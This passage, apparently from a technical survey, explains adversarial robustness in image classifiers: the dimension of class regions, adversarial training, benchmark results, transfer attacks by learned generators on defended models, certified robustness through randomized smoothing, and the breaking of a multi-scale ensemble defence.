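The nearest-neighbour estimate compares each sample's distance to its second-nearest neighbour with its distance to the nearest. In d dimensions, the median ratio of these distances is 2^(1/d), which is 1.41 for two dimensions, 1.035 for 20 and 1.0014 for 500. The number of samples required for an accurate estimate grows exponentially with d, so the values for networks are lower bounds.

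| Network and images | Participation ratio: network | Participation ratio: photographs | Nearest-neighbour estimate: network | Nearest-neighbour estimate: photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary WideResNet, CIFAR-10 (3,072 values) | about 3,060 | about 10 | at least 500 | about 20 |
| Most robust networks, CIFAR-10 | about 250 | about 10 | about 150 | about 24 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50, ImageNet (150,528 values) | over 130,000 | about 20 | not measured | not measured |
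| CLIP, photographs of scenes (150,528 values) | over 135,000 | about 20 | at least 3,450 | about 45 |

For CLIP, the region consists of images whose similarity to a text description is at least 0.6. A string of random letters produced a region about as large as those for real descriptions such as "a photo of a bedroom". Samples from both kinds of region looked like noise.

Salvatore and colleagues argue that if a class's region extends in almost every direction, it must lie close to every image, so a short step from any photograph leads into any class. They illustrate this with a d-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random in the 3,072-dimensional space of images. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is about (3,072 − d)/6, plus a term for the ellipsoid's limited width. In their simulation, the squared distance falls from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids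 to about 50 for full-dimensional ones. But an L∞ budget of 8/255 allows a squared L2 distance of only 3.0, so the simulation does not show that an attack would succeed.

If their argument is right, robust networks should have lower-dimensional regions, and these regions should lie further from a random image. Both predictions held across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, and the same trends appeared on ImageNet. In one network that resisted attack on 71% of images, the regions for deer, dog and horse had participation ratios (a measure of dimension) between 80 and 140, and some images sampled from them looked like the animals. In an older network that resisted attack on 43% of images, the ratios were between 1,397 and 3,016, and the sampled images were unrecognisable.

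The sampling method itself produces part of the correlation between low dimension and robustness. If a tiny change to random noise passes the 90% threshold, the samples are still almost pure noise, which varies in every direction. A robust network requires larger changes, which leave common patterns in the samples. Low dimension may therefore be another way of describing robustness rather than its cause. Training networks specifically to lower the dimension would be a more direct test, but none of these networks had been trained that way.

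The comparison with people is also imperfect. A network's probabilities change continuously with the pixels, so an image above the threshold stays above it after any sufficiently small change. Strictly speaking, every region therefore has all 3,072 dimensions, and the estimates measure how widely and evenly the samples spread. The set of images that people confidently call a cat also extends in every direction, because the cat stays recognisable when any one pixel value changes by one grey level. Natural photographs are only a small part of that set. The finding that many networks confidently classify noise as objects does not depend on this comparison.

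### What adversarial training changes

Mądry and colleagues framed adversarial training as a contest between two optimisations. For a classifier f with weights θ, a loss L, and images x with correct labels y, the objective is

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ), y) ].

For each batch, the program first uses projected gradient descent to search for the perturbation that raises the loss most. It then updates the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. This multiplies the computation needed for training, because every gradient step in the search requires another pass through the network. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) trained its ImageNet classifiers with three such steps and a perturbation limit of 4/255.

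For a linear classifier with two classes, the worst perturbation can be found exactly. It reduces the correct class's lead by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which gave 5.9 in the earlier example. Adversarial training therefore favours weights with a smaller absolute sum, which limits the total effect of many small changes.

The training also changes the gradient with respect to the pixels, which looks like noise in an ordinary classifier but tends to highlight the object in a robust one. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) connects this to the surface of natural images. It proves that for very small random noise, the share of a classifier's response that comes from off-surface noise equals the off-surface share of the squared gradient. In the two-coordinate example, that share is 100/101, or 99%. If training reduces the off-surface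 part of the gradient from 10 to 0.5, the share falls to 20%, and the shortest step that changes the label grows from 0.50 to 4.5.

In their experiments, this kind of robustness appeared after adversarial training and several other methods. This fits the dimpled model, in which robust training would flatten the dimples. But Srinivas and colleagues argue that the relevant surface covers only the parts of an image that bear on the label, such as the cat but not the room behind it. They also describe "excessive" robustness, in which a classifier ignores even those parts. Such a classifier would make the invariance errors that Jacobsen and colleagues found.

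### How robust are current classifiers?

Researchers usually measure robustness with RobustBench, a leaderboard that tests classifiers with AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks. Robust accuracy is the share of images a classifier still labels correctly under attack. The measured value is an upper bound, because a stronger attack might succeed on more images.

| Images and L∞ budget | Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
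|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ordinary training | 94.8% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Mądry and colleagues | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | best on the leaderboard | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ordinary ResNet-50 | 76.5% | 0% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | best on the leaderboard | 78.8% | 62.1% |

The best results come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so there may be better results since. The ImageNet perturbation budget is also only 4 grey levels, while learned generators usually have 10. A robust accuracy of 62% at 4 levels is therefore weak evidence of how the classifier would do against a generator's full perturbation.

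Robust classifiers are usually less accurate on clean images than ordinary models. The gap averages 8.5 percentage points on ImageNet, where all 30 comparisons are between models of the same architecture, and 7.6 points on CIFAR-10. Across the four benchmarks, about half of the comparisons use a related architecture because no figure existed for the exact one. Some of the ordinary ImageNet models used older training recipes, so the gap to a modern version may be larger. The best ImageNet model of any kind reaches 91.0% accuracy, 12.2 points above the most robust one, but the two differ in architecture and training data.

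Under the theory of non-robust features, robust classifiers should be less accurate on ordinary images because they can't rely on faint patterns that help predict the label. A shortage of training data may also lower their accuracy. Salvatore and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Schmidt and colleagues that robust learning can require far more data than ordinary learning, and some of the best robust models train on additional images from diffusion models.

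### Learned generators against defended classifiers

The benchmark by Wang and colleagues also tested learned generators against five defended classifiers, with a budget of 16/255. One defence uses adversarial training and another uses randomized smoothing, which averages predictions over noisy copies of the image. HGD, NRP and DiffPure try to remove the perturbation before classification. The table gives success rates in per cent:

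| Attack | Adversarial training | Randomized smoothing | HGD | NRP | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten gradient steps | 39.7 | 26.2 | 5.9 | 42.3 | 8.7 |
| Feature-level generator | 41.1 | 29.4 | 97.3 | 69.8 | 26.0 |
| Relativistic generator | 42.1 | 31.3 | 94.8 | 70.8 | 32.5 |
| GE-AdvGAN | 41.2 | 36.0 | 73.5 | 59.8 | 45.3 |
| DSVA | 42.5 | 33.2 | 72.7 | 15.3 | 46.9 |
| OPS (per-image) | 60.9 | 69.4 | 98.1 | 92.5 | 88.9 |

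The generators did hardly better than ten simple gradient steps against the adversarially trained classifier. Much of the roughly 40% success rate is probably ordinary error, because the benchmark also counts images the classifier gets wrong without any perturbation. Bunzel reports average error rates on unperturbed images of 37% and 40% for robust ImageNet models from 2019 and 2020.

HGD withstood the simple per-image attack on 94.1% of images, but the feature-level generator fooled it almost every time. So a filter that removes one kind of perturbation may not remove the regular patterns that generators produce.

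These tests measure transfer, so they don't show how well a generator would do if the attacker trained it against the defended classifier itself. Other transfer attacks can also still fool a classifier that resists these generators. OPS fooled the adversarially trained classifier on 60.9% of images, and DRA, which first fine-tunes its source classifier, fooled it on 70.8%.

### Guarantees within a norm

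Most defences have only survived the attacks that someone has tried, whereas a certified defence comes with a proof. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, classify many copies of an image, each with different Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and return the most frequent label. If the top label has a probability of at least p_A under this noise and no other label exceeds p_B, then no perturbation with an L2 norm below

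R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can change the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 99% and p_B = 1%, R is 1.16 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, or about 297 on the 0–255 scale. The guarantee covers every attack within that radius, even one that nobody has invented yet, though it has a small chance of being wrong because the probabilities come from a finite number of noisy copies. It is not a guarantee about perception. Brightening a whole 224 × 224 photograph by 10 grey levels has an L2 norm of about 3,880, far outside the radius, although the picture still shows the same thing. Inside the radius, the proof establishes only that the label stays the same. It does not establish that the label is correct, or that every image there looks the same to people.

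### The multi-scale ensemble

In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) tried to make a classifier robust without adversarial training. Their classifier receives several copies of an image at different resolutions, with added noise and small shifts. It also makes separate predictions from several of its layers and combines them with a rule that limits the influence of any single layer. The design is meant to make it hard for one small perturbation to mislead all resolutions and layers at once.

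"Ensemble Everything Everywhere" reported robust accuracies of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, against AutoAttack with pixel changes of up to 8/255. Both were close to or above the results of the best adversarially trained models of the time. Following the classifier's gradients also turned images into recognisable pictures of the target class, which suggested that the classifier relied on features people use.

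In an independent evaluation, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Jie Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that the defence mostly hid its weaknesses. They showed that the randomness and the combination rule cause gradient masking, which means that attacks guided by the gradients fail even though adversarial examples exist nearby. Attacks adapted to the defence lowered its robust accuracy from 62% to 4% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 1% on CIFAR-100, at the same budget of 8/255. A classifier can therefore have gradients that make sense to people and still react to changes they would hardly notice.
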